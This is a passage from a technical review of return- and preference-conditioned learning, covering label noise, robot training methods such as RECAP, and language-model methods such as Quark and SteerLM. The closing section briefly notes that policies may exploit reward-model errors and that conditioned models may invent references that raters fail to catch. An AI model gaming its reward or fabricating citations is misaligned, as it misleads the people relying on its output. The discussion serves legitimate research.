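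The order of the actions stays the same for any e below 0.5. At 0.5 the labels contain no information, and above 0.5 they favour the worse action. A guidance weight of about 1.65 would restore the share of 0.75 in this example. It wouldn't fully correct for the label noise in general, because an action that never succeeds is still labelled "good" 20% of the time. Correct labels would bring that action's probability to zero, but no finite guidance weight can do so with the noisy labels.

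Flipped labels do far more damage when success is rare. Suppose the two actions succeed 2% and 1% of the time. With correct labels, the better action gets a share of 0.67. With e = 0.2, the labels are "good" for 21.2% and 20.6% of attempts, and the share falls to 0.51. Conditioning can help most when success is rare, as the formula for action-influence showed, but false positives can then easily outnumber real successes.

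All of this assumes that the errors don't depend on the action. Suppose instead that customers reject 30% of the better action's successes because the action looks unfamiliar, and overlook 60% of the worse action's failures. The better action then gets the label "good" 63% of the time and the worse one 72%, so conditioning makes the policy worse. A reward model fitted to those labels would also score the worse action higher.

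An explicit model has two advantages when labels are flipped at random. First, an optimiser can still choose the better action almost every time, provided the model ranks the actions correctly. If people prefer one clip 95% of the time and a fifth of the labels are flipped, the recorded preference falls to 77%, and the fitted difference in reward shrinks from 2.9 to 1.2 but stays positive. Second, the model can include the error rate. Christiano and colleagues did this by assuming that 10% of answers were random, which is equivalent to flipping 5% of them.

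A neural network trained on few comparisons may memorise the mistakes in them. In *RIME*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) try to find the wrong labels while the reward model is learning. Their method relies on a finding from other areas of machine learning that networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise individual errors. A label to which the model assigns a very low probability is therefore likely to be wrong.

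RIME keeps a comparison if the reward model gave the labeled winner a probability above a threshold that changes during training. It reverses the label if that probability was below 0.001, and it leaves out the comparisons in between. The filter needs a reasonable reward model from the beginning, so RIME first trains the model on a substitute reward for visiting unfamiliar states.

Cheng and colleagues tested RIME on robots that collected new data as they learned. A program compared the robots' behaviour and gave the wrong answer up to 30% of the time. The table shows results at the 30% error rate. RIME builds on PEBBLE.

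| Method | Walking robot, return | Pressing a button, success | Hammering, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 431 | 22.0% | 8.6% |
| PEBBLE with label smoothing | 425 | 27.8% | 4.2% |
| PEBBLE, dropping the most surprising labels | 572 | 74.1% | 37.6% |
| RIME | 741 | 80.0% | 58.5% |

Label smoothing treats every label as 95% certain instead of 100%, so it can't distinguish wrong labels from correct ones. Methods that select labels did better, although RIME's hammering result varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 42 points.

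RIME detects labeling errors, but it still needed more labels when errors were common. With 10,000 comparisons, it pressed the button 99.9% of the time at a 10% error rate but only 38.8% of the time at a 30% error rate. Doubling the comparisons to 20,000 raised the success rate at 30% error to 80.0%.

In a smaller test, five students with no knowledge of robotics supplied 100 comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do backflips. Nearly 40% of their answers disagreed with an expert-written reward, but RIME still learned consecutive backflips and clearly outperformed PEBBLE. If the disagreements had been independent errors, the factor 1 − 2e would have shrunk the difference between good and bad behaviour to about a fifth of its size. Many were probably over close calls, and some may have reflected a different opinion about what makes a good backflip.

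Cheng and colleagues did not test a conditioned policy, so their results don't show how the two approaches compare at the same error rate. The approaches can be combined, since a filter like RIME's could clean the comparisons before a conditioned policy learns from them.

### Doing better than the demonstrators

If every demonstration is poor, conditioning can select the least poor behaviour, but the data don't specify what the policy should do when asked for something better. An explicit reward might specify this. But methods that infer a reward from demonstrations usually look for one under which the demonstrator appears almost optimal, so they reproduce the demonstrator's faults. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) instead look for a reward that explains why some demonstrations are better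 than others.

Their method, T-REX, starts with demonstrations ranked from worst to best. It takes random pieces of two trajectories and uses the Bradley-Terry loss to train a reward network to give a higher total reward to the piece from the higher-ranked trajectory. Reinforcement learning then searches for a policy with a high predicted reward. For the running robots, Brown and colleagues drew 5,000 pairs of 50-step pieces from between 9 and 40 trajectories.

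Suppose somebody ranks three drives at 10, 15 and 20 metres per second, with faster being better. A reward that increases with speed fits the ranking, and optimising that reward can lead to driving at 25, which is better still. A return-conditioned policy has no example of driving at 25. But a reward that peaks at 20 fits the ranking equally well, so T-REX depends on the reward network extrapolating correctly.

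Brown and colleagues report that policies learned with T-REX outperformed the best demonstration on several benchmark tasks, often scoring more than twice as high, and that the method performed well even with considerable noise in the rankings. The method itself produces some wrong labels, because good and bad trajectories each contain both good and bad moments. After learning the reward, T-REX also lets the agent practise in a simulator, which a purely offline learner can't do.

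*Inferring Preferences from Demonstrations in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Mannion and Mason, 2024) describes a related method, D-REX, which adds random noise to a policy to create worse demonstrations. More noise usually makes behaviour worse, so the amount of noise can replace a person's ranking of the demonstrations. This assumption fails if the original policy is so bad that random actions improve it.

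Shah and Ziebart (2024), in *Minimally Subdominant Decision Transformer*, combine conditioning with the aim of outperforming the demonstrators. They score each trajectory by how far it falls short of beating the others by a set margin on several measures of cost. If the margin is 1 and another trajectory has a cost of 5, a trajectory with a cost of 5 falls short by 1 and one with a cost of 3 falls short by 0. They use the negative of the total shortfall as the return and train a decision transformer on the relabelled log. The costs can be chosen by hand or learned from comparisons.

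Across nine running-robot datasets, this method averaged 65.2 with hand-chosen costs and 64.7 with learned ones, against 74.7 for a decision transformer with the true rewards. Almost all of the gap came from three datasets that recorded agents while they were still learning. On those, the method averaged 36.6 and 35.0, against 62.0 with the true rewards. It therefore did worst on mixed-quality data, where good labels should matter most.

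### Inferring what an imperfect demonstrator wanted

When there are several objectives, a demonstration can also reveal how the demonstrator weighted them. In the motorway example, the fast drive is better for any weight on time above about 0.64, so someone who chooses it could have a weight of 0.7 or 0.9, and either estimate leads to the right policy. Mistakes make the weights harder to infer, because an inattentive driver who goes slowly looks the same as one who wants to save energy.

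The method of Lu and colleagues, dynamic weight-based preference inference, learns to work backwards from behaviour to weights:

1. Train an agent by reinforcement learning to act well for any preference vector.
2. Run it with many different vectors to produce demonstrations. In half of them, let it choose randomly among its best few actions, so that it sometimes takes the second or third best.
3. Train a network to predict the preference vector from each demonstration's total reward on each objective.

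The inference network then works without querying the user or doing further reinforcement learning. Lu and colleagues compared it with two older methods, which guess some weights, train an agent with them, compare the agent's returns with the demonstrator's, and try again.

In all the tests, half of the demonstrations were suboptimal. In a version of Deep Sea Treasure, the method always inferred weights that led to the right treasure. Two other tests measured error as the squared difference between an agent's returns with the inferred weights and the returns with the true weights. In a traffic game with five objectives, this error was 95% and 98% lower than for the two older methods. In an item-collecting game with six objectives, it was about 75% lower than for both.

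These tests favoured the new method, because the suboptimal demonstrations came from the same procedure that generated its training data. People make other kinds of mistake, such as repeatedly misjudging a gap in traffic. The method also needs a simulator and a known reward for each objective. Lin and colleagues estimate the preference by dividing a trajectory's returns by their sum. This needs only the recorded returns, but it doesn't distinguish a preference from a mistake.

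*Promptable Behaviors* (2023) infers preference weights from demonstrations by searching for the weights under which a preference-conditioned policy gives the demonstrated actions the highest probability. Suppose a driver goes fast on eight stretches out of ten. If one set of weights makes the policy go fast 90% of the time and another makes it go fast 50% of the time, the ten choices are about 4.4 times as probable under the first set. The two slow stretches make the first set less likely but don't rule it out, so the method can tolerate occasional mistakes as long as the policy gives them some probability.

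### When all the demonstrators are experts

Suppose every trajectory in a log achieves the best possible return, R*. By Bayes' rule, conditioning on R* multiplies each action's probability under the behaviour policy by P(R* | s, a) / P(R* | s). Both terms of this ratio are 1 for any state and action in the log, so conditioning leaves the policy unchanged and gives the same result as behaviour cloning. In Russo's terms, action-influence is zero. Guidance can't help either, because it raises the ratio to a power and the result is still 1.

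The label also adds little when the demonstrators are nearly perfect, as with the slot machines that paid out 99% and 90% of the time.

Bhargava and colleagues tested how much the return contributes by removing it from a decision transformer and keeping the rest of the architecture the same. The table gives average success rates on the robot-arm tasks. Both transformers received only the current step. The first two rows use data on two tasks from a program at different stages of learning, and the others use human demonstrations of four tasks.

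| Data | Transformer without return | Decision transformer | Small cloning network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program, reward only at the end | 63.3 | 94.4 | 65.0 |
| Program, frequent rewards | 56.0 | 88.2 | 62.0 |
| One skilled person | 61.7 | 62.7 | 75.8 |
| People of mixed skill | 53.0 | 54.2 | 62.5 |

Adding the return raised the success rate by more than 30 percentage points on the program's data but by only about one point on the human data. Cloning did better than the decision transformer on human demonstrations, but the transformer without a return was just as far behind. The disadvantage therefore came from the architecture, or from its need for more data than the few hundred human demonstrations, rather than from conditioning.

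The last row is more surprising because those people were not all experts. But completing the task earned a fixed reward, so a clumsy success had the same return as an elegant one. The less skilled people usually took longer, so a label based on time might have distinguished them where the return could not. The label needs to vary with the quality of the behaviour, and a log can contain many flaws that its rewards don't measure.

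Expert data also limit explicit models. T-REX can't learn from a ranking in which every trajectory ties, and expert data give a value function little evidence about what happens after a bad action. If the experts share one goal, plain behavior cloning is the obvious starting point.

Labelling demonstrations by expertise is a poor choice if the demonstrators have different goals. Suppose that the fast drivers in the motorway log are in a hurry, while the slow ones want to save electricity. Each drives perfectly for their own purpose, so every drive is labelled "expert" and the label doesn't distinguish the fast drives from the slow ones. Cloning still picks each speed half the time, while a policy that also receives the drivers' preferences can drive fast every time for a user in a hurry.

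This is why the preference vector helped so much on D4MORL's expert data, and why Lin and colleagues found that policies for opposite preferences behaved almost identically when both learned from everyone's demonstrations. The vector adds nothing in states where all the experts act alike, such as when a car ahead brakes suddenly.

The preference vector must be reasonably accurate, though. If a fifth of the drives in each half of this log are labeled with the other group's preference, a policy asked to hurry will drive slowly 20% of the time, even though every recorded drive was perfect for one of the two groups. A guidance weight of 3 would reduce that to under 2%, because most of the labels are still correct.

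## Does conditioning on a better-or-worse label work on robots?

Conditioning on a better-or-worse label works on robots, at least on the tasks researchers have tried. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, used such a label to more than double the number of successful runs per hour on two hard tasks, folding varied laundry and making espresso. Most systems that use these labels get them from a learned value model, so they combine explicit modelling with conditioning. The gains depend on how accurate the label is and how strongly the policy responds to it. For some robot models, discarding the worse data works better than labelling it.

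### One network, with and without the label

CFGRL (Frans et al.) uses an already-trained value function to label each recorded action "good" if its estimated advantage is at least zero and "bad" otherwise. A single network then learns to imitate all the actions given their labels, with the label hidden in a random 10% of cases. The network therefore learns both a policy for "good" and a policy that covers all the data.

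The network uses flow matching, a method closely related to diffusion. In training, the algorithm mixes a recorded action a with random noise z to get (1 − t)z + ta, where t is a random number between 0 and 1. The network takes this mixture, t, the state and the label as input, and learns to predict a − z, the direction from the noise to the action.

At run time, the algorithm starts from noise and takes 16 small steps in the predicted direction. At each step it asks the network for two predictions and combines them:

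direction = unlabelled prediction + w × (prediction for "good" − unlabelled prediction)

Suppose the unlabelled policy's acceleration averages 0.2 and the "good" policy's averages 0.3, with the same bell-shaped spread. The guided policy's acceleration then averages 0.2 + 0.1w, where w is the guidance weight (the exponent in the earlier formula). That gives 0.3 for plain conditioning (w = 1) and 0.5 for w = 3.

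### The same value function, used in different ways

The usual way to get a policy from a value function by supervised learning is weighted regression, which weights each imitated action by exp(advantage/β). If β is 0.1, an action with an advantage of +0.3 gets about 400 times the weight of one with −0.3, so a few examples can dominate a training step. CFGRL gives every example the same weight.

Frans and colleagues gave several methods the same value function and compared them on 17 simulated tasks. The table shows success rates for some of the clearest wins and losses. Flow Q-learning trains a policy to choose actions with high estimated values while staying close to the data.

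| Task | Weighted regression with diffusion | Flow Q-learning | CFGRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square nut on a peg, one skilled demonstrator | 15.6 | 4.4 | 50.0 |
| Moving a can, demonstrators of mixed skill | 64.4 | 41.1 | 77.8 |
| Four-legged robot playing football | 14.2 | 31.7 | 41.7 |
| Moving a single cube | 40.0 | 56.7 | 45.8 |
| Four-legged robot in a maze with teleporters | 5.0 | 37.5 | 19.2 |
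| Point in a large maze | 98.3 | 98.3 | 75.0 |

CFGRL beat weighted regression with diffusion on 14 of the 17 tasks, tied on one and lost on two. In the large maze, the standard deviation of CFGRL's score over four runs was 43.3, which is what three perfect runs and one complete failure would give. The researchers tuned every method's main setting separately for each task. Tuning CFGRL's w needs no retraining, but it still takes trial runs.

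CFGRL needs no value function when a goal replaces the label. The algorithm compares a policy that is given the goal with one that isn't, and amplifies the difference. With w fixed at 3, this did better than plain goal conditioning on 17 of 24 simulated tasks, tied on four and did worse on three. Some gains were large, such as from 4% to 30% in a giant maze and from 13% to 37% on a cube task that used camera images. Many others were small, as were the losses, and every method scored close to zero on several tasks.

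Guidance had mixed results when one policy chose intermediate goals and another pursued them. It raised success from 23% to 64% for a simulated humanoid in a medium-sized maze, but lowered it from 75% to 57% in the large point maze.

### Learning from a robot's own attempts

RECAP, the training method of the vision-language-action model *π∗0.6*, applies the same idea to real robots:

1. Run the policy on a task. A person marks each attempt as a success or failure, and sometimes takes control to correct a mistake.
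2. Train a value model on all the data collected for the task so far.
3. Estimate the advantage of every recorded action, and label it positive if it exceeds a threshold.
4. Train the policy to imitate all the data, good and bad, with "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" as extra text. Hide this text 30% of the time.
5. Run the new policy with "Advantage: positive", and repeat.

The reward is −1 for each step, with a large penalty if the attempt fails. If every attempt succeeds, the value of a state is minus the expected number of steps left. The value model divides the possible values into 201 bins and predicts a probability for each. Its estimate is the probability-weighted average of the bins.

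During fine-tuning, RECAP calculates the advantage over 50 steps. For example, if the value model predicts that the robot needs 2,000 more steps to grasp a shirt, and 50 steps later predicts 1,900 more, the advantage is −50 − 1,900 + 2,000 = +50, because the robot is 50 steps ahead of the first prediction. If the grasp slips and the second prediction is 2,100, the advantage is −150.

The value model learns from the returns that followed each state, so it estimates how well the behaviour in the data performs. Physical Intelligence acknowledges that value learning aimed at a better policy could work better, but found this version simple and very reliable.

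RECAP is one of the hybrids described earlier, in which an explicit model, here a value model, supplies the label and the policy is trained to condition on it. The robot doesn't need the value model at run time.

RECAP labels every human correction as positive, regardless of the value model's output. This assumes that the person always corrects well, so the policy will learn from a clumsy correction as if it were a good one. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) uses the same rule for humanoid robots in shops, in a version of RECAP that trains only a small part of the value model, which takes about an hour and a half.

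### What RECAP achieved

Physical Intelligence compared the final policy with one that had the same advantage-conditioned pre-training and then learned the task from demonstrations. Adding the robot's own attempts and the corrections more than doubled successful runs per hour on varied laundry and espresso, and roughly halved the failure rate. Success rates exceeded 90% on every task except varied laundry. The company ran the espresso robot for 13 hours without a break.

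Performance didn't always improve after the first round. For T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts each, with no human corrections, raised the number of successful runs per hour by 50%. For box assembly, the hourly number fell after the first round, then rose to twice its starting level after the second. Each box assembly round had 600 unassisted attempts and 360 with corrections.

RECAP could also remove a specific fault. The earlier policy often folded a T-shirt with the collar facing the wrong way. The preferred result was conveyed only by a success-or-failure label, and success required the collar to face up. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the policy succeeded 97% of the time.

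On the T-shirts and shorts, *π∗0.6* completed far more runs per hour than policies trained on the same data by weighted regression or by PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm. The weighted-regression policy succeeded reasonably often but was slow. PPO was stable only with very small updates, and it performed poorly with them.

This is good evidence for RECAP as a whole but weaker evidence for conditioning alone. The weighted-regression policy started from a model without advantage-conditioned pre-training, so it differed from RECAP's policy in more than the final training method. PPO normally collects fresh data after each small update, which was impractical on real robots. However, both alternatives benefited from learning on data that RECAP's improving policies had collected.

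### Better estimates of advantage

RECAP gives every step before the end the same reward. A secure grasp and a slipping one may look equally close to completion, and the value model can learn the difference only from how the attempts later turned out. *DistAL* (O'Mahoney and Havoutis, 2026) replaces the reward for each step with a measure of how familiar the camera image looks. It compares the image with the ten most similar ones in the robot's original training data and gives a lower reward the further the image is from them. It keeps the penalty for failure because otherwise a robot could score well by staying in familiar positions and doing nothing.

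They tested this on two tasks with a pair of real arms, leaving the rest of a RECAP-style method unchanged.

| Task | Original policy | RECAP-style reward | DistAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unplugging an ethernet cable | 46% | 72% | 87% |
| Removing a pen lid | 42% | 48% | 52% |

The larger gain on the cable task makes sense because its failures are easier to see. A cable that is still plugged in looks wrong, and over a whole attempt the familiarity score ranked a failure below a success 94% of the time. Pen-lid failures usually began with a correct grasp that slipped under load, which is hard to see on camera, and the score ranked them below successes only 66% of the time. With about 50 trials per method, the four-point gain on the pen lid could easily be chance, and even the 15-point gain on the cable is not conclusive.

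In simulation, most of the gain came from conditioning itself. Average success was 75.1% for the original policy, 77.2% with the RECAP-style reward and 78.4% with DistAL. Both conditioned policies improved greatly when the camera moved but got worse when the layout or the wording of the instruction changed. With new layouts, success fell from 77.8% to 64.0% for both. O'Mahoney and Havoutis suggest that these changes require different behaviour although the scene still looks familiar, so neither reward could be used to tell success from failure early on.

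### Making the policy use the label

A correct label is useful only if it changes what the policy does. In *ALIGN*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) treat estimating the label and getting the policy to act on it as separate problems. They trained policies on 100 ordinary demonstrations and 100 that included deliberate failures followed by recoveries.

For the first problem, they train a classifier on pairs of images from ordinary demonstrations. It learns to label a pair "positive" if the second image comes more than 30 frames after the first, and "negative" otherwise. When the robot fumbles, the task makes little visible progress, so the classifier should label the pair "negative" even though time has passed. Using the classifier avoids subtracting two uncertain value estimates and thresholding the difference.

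To address the second problem, ALIGN changes how the label enters the network. In RECAP, the label is text, which has to pass through a large language model before it affects the part that produces actions. ALIGN instead uses the label to rescale the numbers in every layer of that part. The table shows success over 30 trials of each task.

| Source of the label | How it enters | Stacking bowls | Hanging a key |
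|---|---|---|---|
| No label | – | 50.0% | 3.3% |
| RECAP-style threshold | Text | 50.0% | 26.7% |
| ALIGN's classifier | Text | 70.0% | 40.0% |
| ALIGN's classifier | Every action layer | 90.0% | 56.7% |

To measure expression directly, the researchers also held the image and the partly formed action fixed, changed only the label, and checked whether the predicted direction changed consistently. Across six ways of feeding in the label, success rates tended to be higher when the change was more consistent. The same problem affected ordinary instructions. A policy trained on three tasks never unscrewed a bottle cap when it had only the written instruction, but succeeded 73.3% of the time when the task's identity also entered through the action layers.

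The RECAP-style rule in this experiment labels the top 70% of frames positive and the rest negative, however few mistakes the data contain. ALIGN's classifier marked 4.0% to 5.7% of the training frames negative. If the classifier was roughly right, the fixed rule mislabelled many good frames, and a different threshold might have narrowed the gap between RECAP's labels and ALIGN's. With 30 trials, the 95% intervals for the two ways of feeding in ALIGN's label overlap on both tasks.

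### Why not just throw the bad data away?

If learning were perfect, labelling the bad data would produce the same policy as discarding it. In practice, labelling can help because the network also learns from the bad data, which may include objects and movements that are rare in the good examples.

Wang and colleagues tested label conditioning on a robot opening a wardrobe door. A policy trained on all the data without labels succeeded in 34% of 50 trials. Discarding the 5.7% of frames that their classifier marked negative raised this to 76%, and conditioning on the labels raised it to 86%. Most of the gain therefore came from identifying the bad frames. Conditioning added five more successes in 50 trials, which could be chance, though the conditioned policy's successful runs were also about seven seconds faster.

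Filtering whole attempts can be much less useful, because a successful attempt may contain many mistakes. When O'Mahoney and Havoutis trained their simulated robot only on its successful attempts, average success was 74.8%, no better than the original 75.1%.

The most direct comparison of these approaches found no approach that works best on every model. *What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining* (2026) tested conditioning, weighting and filtering on three vision-language-action models, with four combinations of reward and label detail for each. Its best-performing form of conditioning raised average success over plain cloning by a relative 1% for π0.5, 74% for SmolVLA and 8% for X-VLA. On π0.5, conditioning and weighting did about equally well, and both beat filtering. SmolVLA did best with conditioning. On X-VLA, filtering beat conditioning in all four combinations.

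### What a single bit loses

Cutting the advantage to one bit discards its size. Suppose a log contains 100 grasps of the same shirt. Compared with the average, 10 of them save 60 steps, 30 save 10 steps, and 60 take 15 extra steps. If every grasp with a positive advantage gets the label "good", the conditioned policy uses the best grasp only a quarter of the time and saves 22.5 steps on average. Exact guidance can't improve on this, because both kinds of good grasp get the same label. Weighted regression with β = 20 keeps the difference and would save 43.5 steps on average.

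But a binary label also limits the harm from a bad estimate. If the value model overrates one of these grasps by 100 steps, weighted regression gives it about 150 (e⁵) times the weight it should have. With the binary label, a bad grasp can at most count as much as a good one.

A stricter threshold also favours the best actions. If only the top 10% of grasps count as good, the policy in this example always uses the best grasp and saves 60 steps. But the policy then has fewer positive examples to learn from, and errors in the value model are more likely to determine which grasps count as good.

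Physical Intelligence set its thresholds so that about 30% of the data counted as positive in pre-training and generally about 40% in fine-tuning. For the T-shirts and shorts, it used only 10%, because the policy already succeeded nearly every time but was slow, and a strict threshold picks out the fastest behaviour.

ALIGN did no better with finer labels. With the label as text, success at hanging a key fell from 40.0% with two classes to 20.0% with three and 16.7% with four. The extra classes only divided the same rough measure of progress more finely, so these results don't rule out a benefit from accurate estimates of quality. ACT, described earlier, feeds in the advantage as a number, so it doesn't have to divide it into classes.

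### What strong guidance does to actions

In the acceleration example, w = 3 gave an average of 0.5. If no recorded driver accelerated at more than 0.4, the policy would mostly choose actions outside the data. The exact formula would give those actions zero probability, but a network's bell curve has tails that extend past the largest recorded action, and guidance magnifies them.

Physical Intelligence found that high guidance weights pushed its robots' actions to the edge of what the model had learned and made their movements too aggressive. It therefore relied mainly on the threshold to favour better actions. Its robots used a weight of 1 by default, and weights between 1.5 and 2.5 where those helped. In CFGRL's simulated tasks, success generally rose with the guidance weight, but on some tasks it fell once the weight passed a certain point.

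The useful range of guidance weights can be very narrow. *Policy Gradient Guidance Enables Test Time Control* (Qi, Tang and Zhu, 2025) adds guidance to PPO, which involves neither diffusion nor a quality label. The method amplifies the difference between the policy's prediction and one that ignores the state, so the policy responds more strongly to the state. On a simple pole-balancing task, a partly trained policy improved steadily as the weight rose from 1 to 20. But for a simulated two-legged walker, the average return was 2,296 at a weight of 1, 3,509 at 1.2 and 2,254 at 1.5. Ordinary PPO scored 3,056, and its uncertainty range overlaps with that of the best guided result.

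Qi and colleagues also found that hiding the input 10% of the time, which is standard for guided diffusion models, made training unstable on tasks with continuous movement. An agent that learns from its own actions collects worse data whenever it acts without seeing the state. CFGRL doesn't have this problem because it learns from a fixed log.

### Letting a user pick the best runs

PrefPI, Rho and colleagues' method, deliberately uses guidance to go beyond the data. It also replaces the value model with a person's choice. In each round, the robot makes 30 to 50 attempts and the user picks the ones they like best. The network learns to imitate these picks with the marker described earlier, and to imitate all the successful attempts so far without it. The robot then runs with the marker and a guidance weight of 5, and the user picks from these new attempts in the next round.

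The user never has to give a score. If they pick the best two of five attempts, an attempt that is better than 80% of the robot's usual behaviour has an 82% chance of being picked, and a median one has a 31% chance. Better attempts are always at least as likely to be picked as worse ones, which the theory of guidance requires. Raising the ratio between those two chances to the fifth power increases it from 2.6 to about 124.

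In a test where a real robot arm carried a cube to a plate, three rounds of 50 attempts raised the cube's maximum height from 10.7 to 19.8 cm, enough to clear an obstacle. In a separate test, five rounds of 30 attempts cut the task time from 19.8 to 10.8 seconds. The success rate stayed above 90% in most rounds.

Changes this large required guidance. In simulation, repeatedly imitating the preferred attempts without guidance hardly changed the robot's behaviour. But when the aim was only to raise the success rate on tasks the robot already completed about half the time, imitation without guidance did slightly better than PrefPI on two of three tasks.

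PrefPI labels whole attempts, so every movement in a preferred attempt counts as preferred. This suits aims that depend on the whole movement, such as speed or height, better than it would suit correcting a single mistake in a long task. The simulated tests with a vision-language-action model used measured speed or distance in place of a user's preferences, so they don't show how well the method handles a person whose preferences are inconsistent.

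The most aggressive steering of the simulated vision-language-action model reduced its success rate by 20% to 30%. Success also dropped to about 30% on another simulated task, in which an arm had to take a detour before lifting an object. The initial policy's detours on that task differed by only about 1%, so the user had little to choose between.

Rho and colleagues then tested the effect of variety directly. They trained two initial policies on demonstrations of carrying a bowl at an average height of 15 cm. The heights ranged from 12.5 to 17.5 cm in one set and from 14 to 16 cm in the other. After steering, the policy trained on the wider range reached about 24 cm and still succeeded more than 85% of the time. The other reached only about 20 cm, and its success rate fell to roughly 50%.

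## How are language models conditioned on preferences, and what are the risks?

A language model can take a preference as a tag, a set of scores, written feedback or a record of the user's past choices, placed before the text it generates. In several tests from 2022 and 2023, models conditioned on preferences did at least as well as models trained by reinforcement learning, though some of the comparisons were uneven. The main risk is that a conditioned model also learns the behaviour people don't want, and whoever controls the input can ask for it. Training against a reward model has a different weakness, because the policy may learn to exploit the reward model's errors.

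### Why text suits conditioning

The luck problem described earlier doesn't arise while a language model is writing, because choosing a token just adds it to the text. Luck can still enter through the user's next message in a conversation, which the model doesn't control, and through the label. If a model invents a reference and the rater doesn't check it, the answer counts as good, and a model conditioned on "good" will invent references as often as invented ones appear among approved answers.

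Language models need little modification to accept a preference. They already continue a text in a way that fits its beginning, so a few words at the start can serve as the preference input. Most methods also score a whole answer once, so there are no step-by-step rewards to subtract from a target as the model writes.

### Tags for good and bad text

Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, adapted the decision transformer to text. Quark repeats four steps:

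1. The model continues a set of prompts, and a scoring program rates each continuation.
2. The algorithm sorts all the continuations collected so far by score, divides them into equal groups (five in the main test), and gives each group its own token.
3. The model learns to predict each continuation from the prompt and the group's token. A KL penalty keeps it close to the original model.
4. The model writes new continuations with the top group's token, and these join the data.

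In the main test, GPT-2 continued prompts that often lead to insults or threats. The table compares Quark with PPO, the policy-gradient algorithm mentioned earlier. Perplexity measures how poorly a larger language model predicts the text, so lower values suggest more fluent writing.

| Model | Average toxicity of the worst of 25 continuations | Chance that at least one of 25 is toxic | Perplexity |
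|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 0.527 | 52.0% | 11.3 |
| PPO | 0.218 | 4.4% | 14.3 |
| Quark | 0.196 | 3.5% | 12.5 |

The same commercial classifier supplied the reward and measured the toxicity, so the human ratings are more informative. On these prompts, people judged Quark's text less toxic than PPO's 12% of the time, and PPO's less toxic 12% of the time. They judged Quark's text more fluent 28% of the time and PPO's more fluent 18% of the time.

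Quark did better when it also trained on the bad continuations. In a validation test, training only on the best fifth lowered average worst-case toxicity from 0.194 to 0.115, but perplexity rose from 12.7 to 21.9 and the text became much more repetitive. Fresh samples reduced the chance of a toxic continuation to 3.5%, compared with 18.3% when the original GPT-2 wrote all the training text. This fits the earlier limit on a single round of conditioning, since a tag given to a fifth of the data can raise an answer's probability at most fivefold.

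Quark corrects a model already trained on internet text. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) instead added tags from the start of training. They used an automatic scorer to rate every sentence or line of the training data, and put a "good" or "bad" tag in front of each one. They trained small models of 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens, with three separate aims: avoiding toxic text, not leaking personal information, and following a style guide for Python code.

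Conditioning on "good" reduced the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Using the tags throughout training also worked better than adding them later. A model trained this way scored 0.0013 detected items of personal information per character, compared with 0.0018 for a model that saw tags only in the second half of training. The gap was wider when the tags appeared only in the last tenth.

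Discarding low-scoring documents was the strongest alternative to conditioning. For code style, it beat conditioning, but it did worse on the other two measures of undesirable text. On two of the three tasks, it also moved the model further from a capable reference model than any other method did. Conditioning roughly matched ordinary pretraining on language tests but did worse at writing working code. These experiments don't show how tags compare with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Korbak and colleagues tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty but left it out because their results were not competitive.

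The tagged model learns to predict the tags along with the text, so it could generate a "bad" tag itself and continue in that style. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) describes how to prevent this by setting the probability of the "bad" tag to zero whenever the model generates text.

### Showing a good answer beside a bad one

A tag on a single answer doesn't show why that answer is better than the alternatives. *Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback* (Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel, 2023) trains a model on sequences that contain both a better and a worse answer to the same question, each introduced by words such as "good" and "bad". The model learns to predict the answers but not the feedback words. Because two answers to one question are often similar, the model could copy the first, so the algorithm hides up to 5% of the earlier tokens during training.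 At run time, the prompt ends with "good".

Seventy-five people compared the results on summaries of online posts and on dialogue. The table gives the average percentage of comparisons each side won, and the rest were ties.

| Chain of Hindsight against | Summaries: won | Summaries: lost | Dialogue: won | Dialogue: lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning the preferred answers | 44.0 | 28.2 | 39.4 | 19.1 |
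| One tag per answer | 42.3 | 29.6 | 36.8 | 22.1 |
| Reward model and PPO | 45.3 | 30.8 | 36.9 | 23.4 |

Showing the two answers together helped noticeably compared with tagging each answer separately, when both versions used the same kind of feedback. The wording of the feedback mattered less. When the researchers replaced descriptive phrases with plain "good" and "bad", people rated the two versions equal 74.3% of the time, preferred the descriptive version 15.1% of the time, and preferred the plain version 10.6% of the time.

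The comparison with PPO is encouraging but limited. Liu and colleagues ran and tuned the PPO baseline themselves, on models that are small by current standards, and reinforcement learning is sensitive to such choices. Their dialogue test also inserted the model's replies into existing conversations instead of letting people talk to it. Chain of Hindsight did slightly worse than cloning with the smallest models and outperformed it only with larger ones.

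### Scores for several qualities

The single tag "good" combines qualities that a user may want to set separately. *SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) replaces it with scores from 0 to 9 for seven attributes, including quality, helpfulness, humour and toxicity. One model learns to predict these scores from human ratings, then labels a much larger collection of conversations. A second model learns to write each answer given the question and its scores. Finally, the second model writes new answers with quality set to 9, the first model scores them, and the second trains again on the results.

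The rescoring step is useful because the model sometimes misses its target. If the model is conditioned on quality 9 and the predictor rates its answer 6, the answer enters the next round of training labeled 6, so the model can learn from it without treating it as an example of quality 9.

GPT-4 compared SteerLM with other models on 80 prompts and gave each answer a score out of 10. SteerLM, with 43 billion parameters, scored 104.2% of ChatGPT-3.5's total, while a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained with human feedback scored 94.2%. The two were built on different base models, so the ten-point gap can't be attributed to conditioning. The LLaMA model scored 93.2% before reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning added only one point in this run. Guanaco, a larger model fine-tuned with neither conditioning nor reinforcement learning, scored 102.4%.

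*Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) reports a less favourable result from testing its own version of SteerLM on dialogue. The model drifted far from its starting point and had very high perplexity. A model conditioned on feedback written by GPT-3.5 stayed about as close to the starting model as one trained with DPO did.

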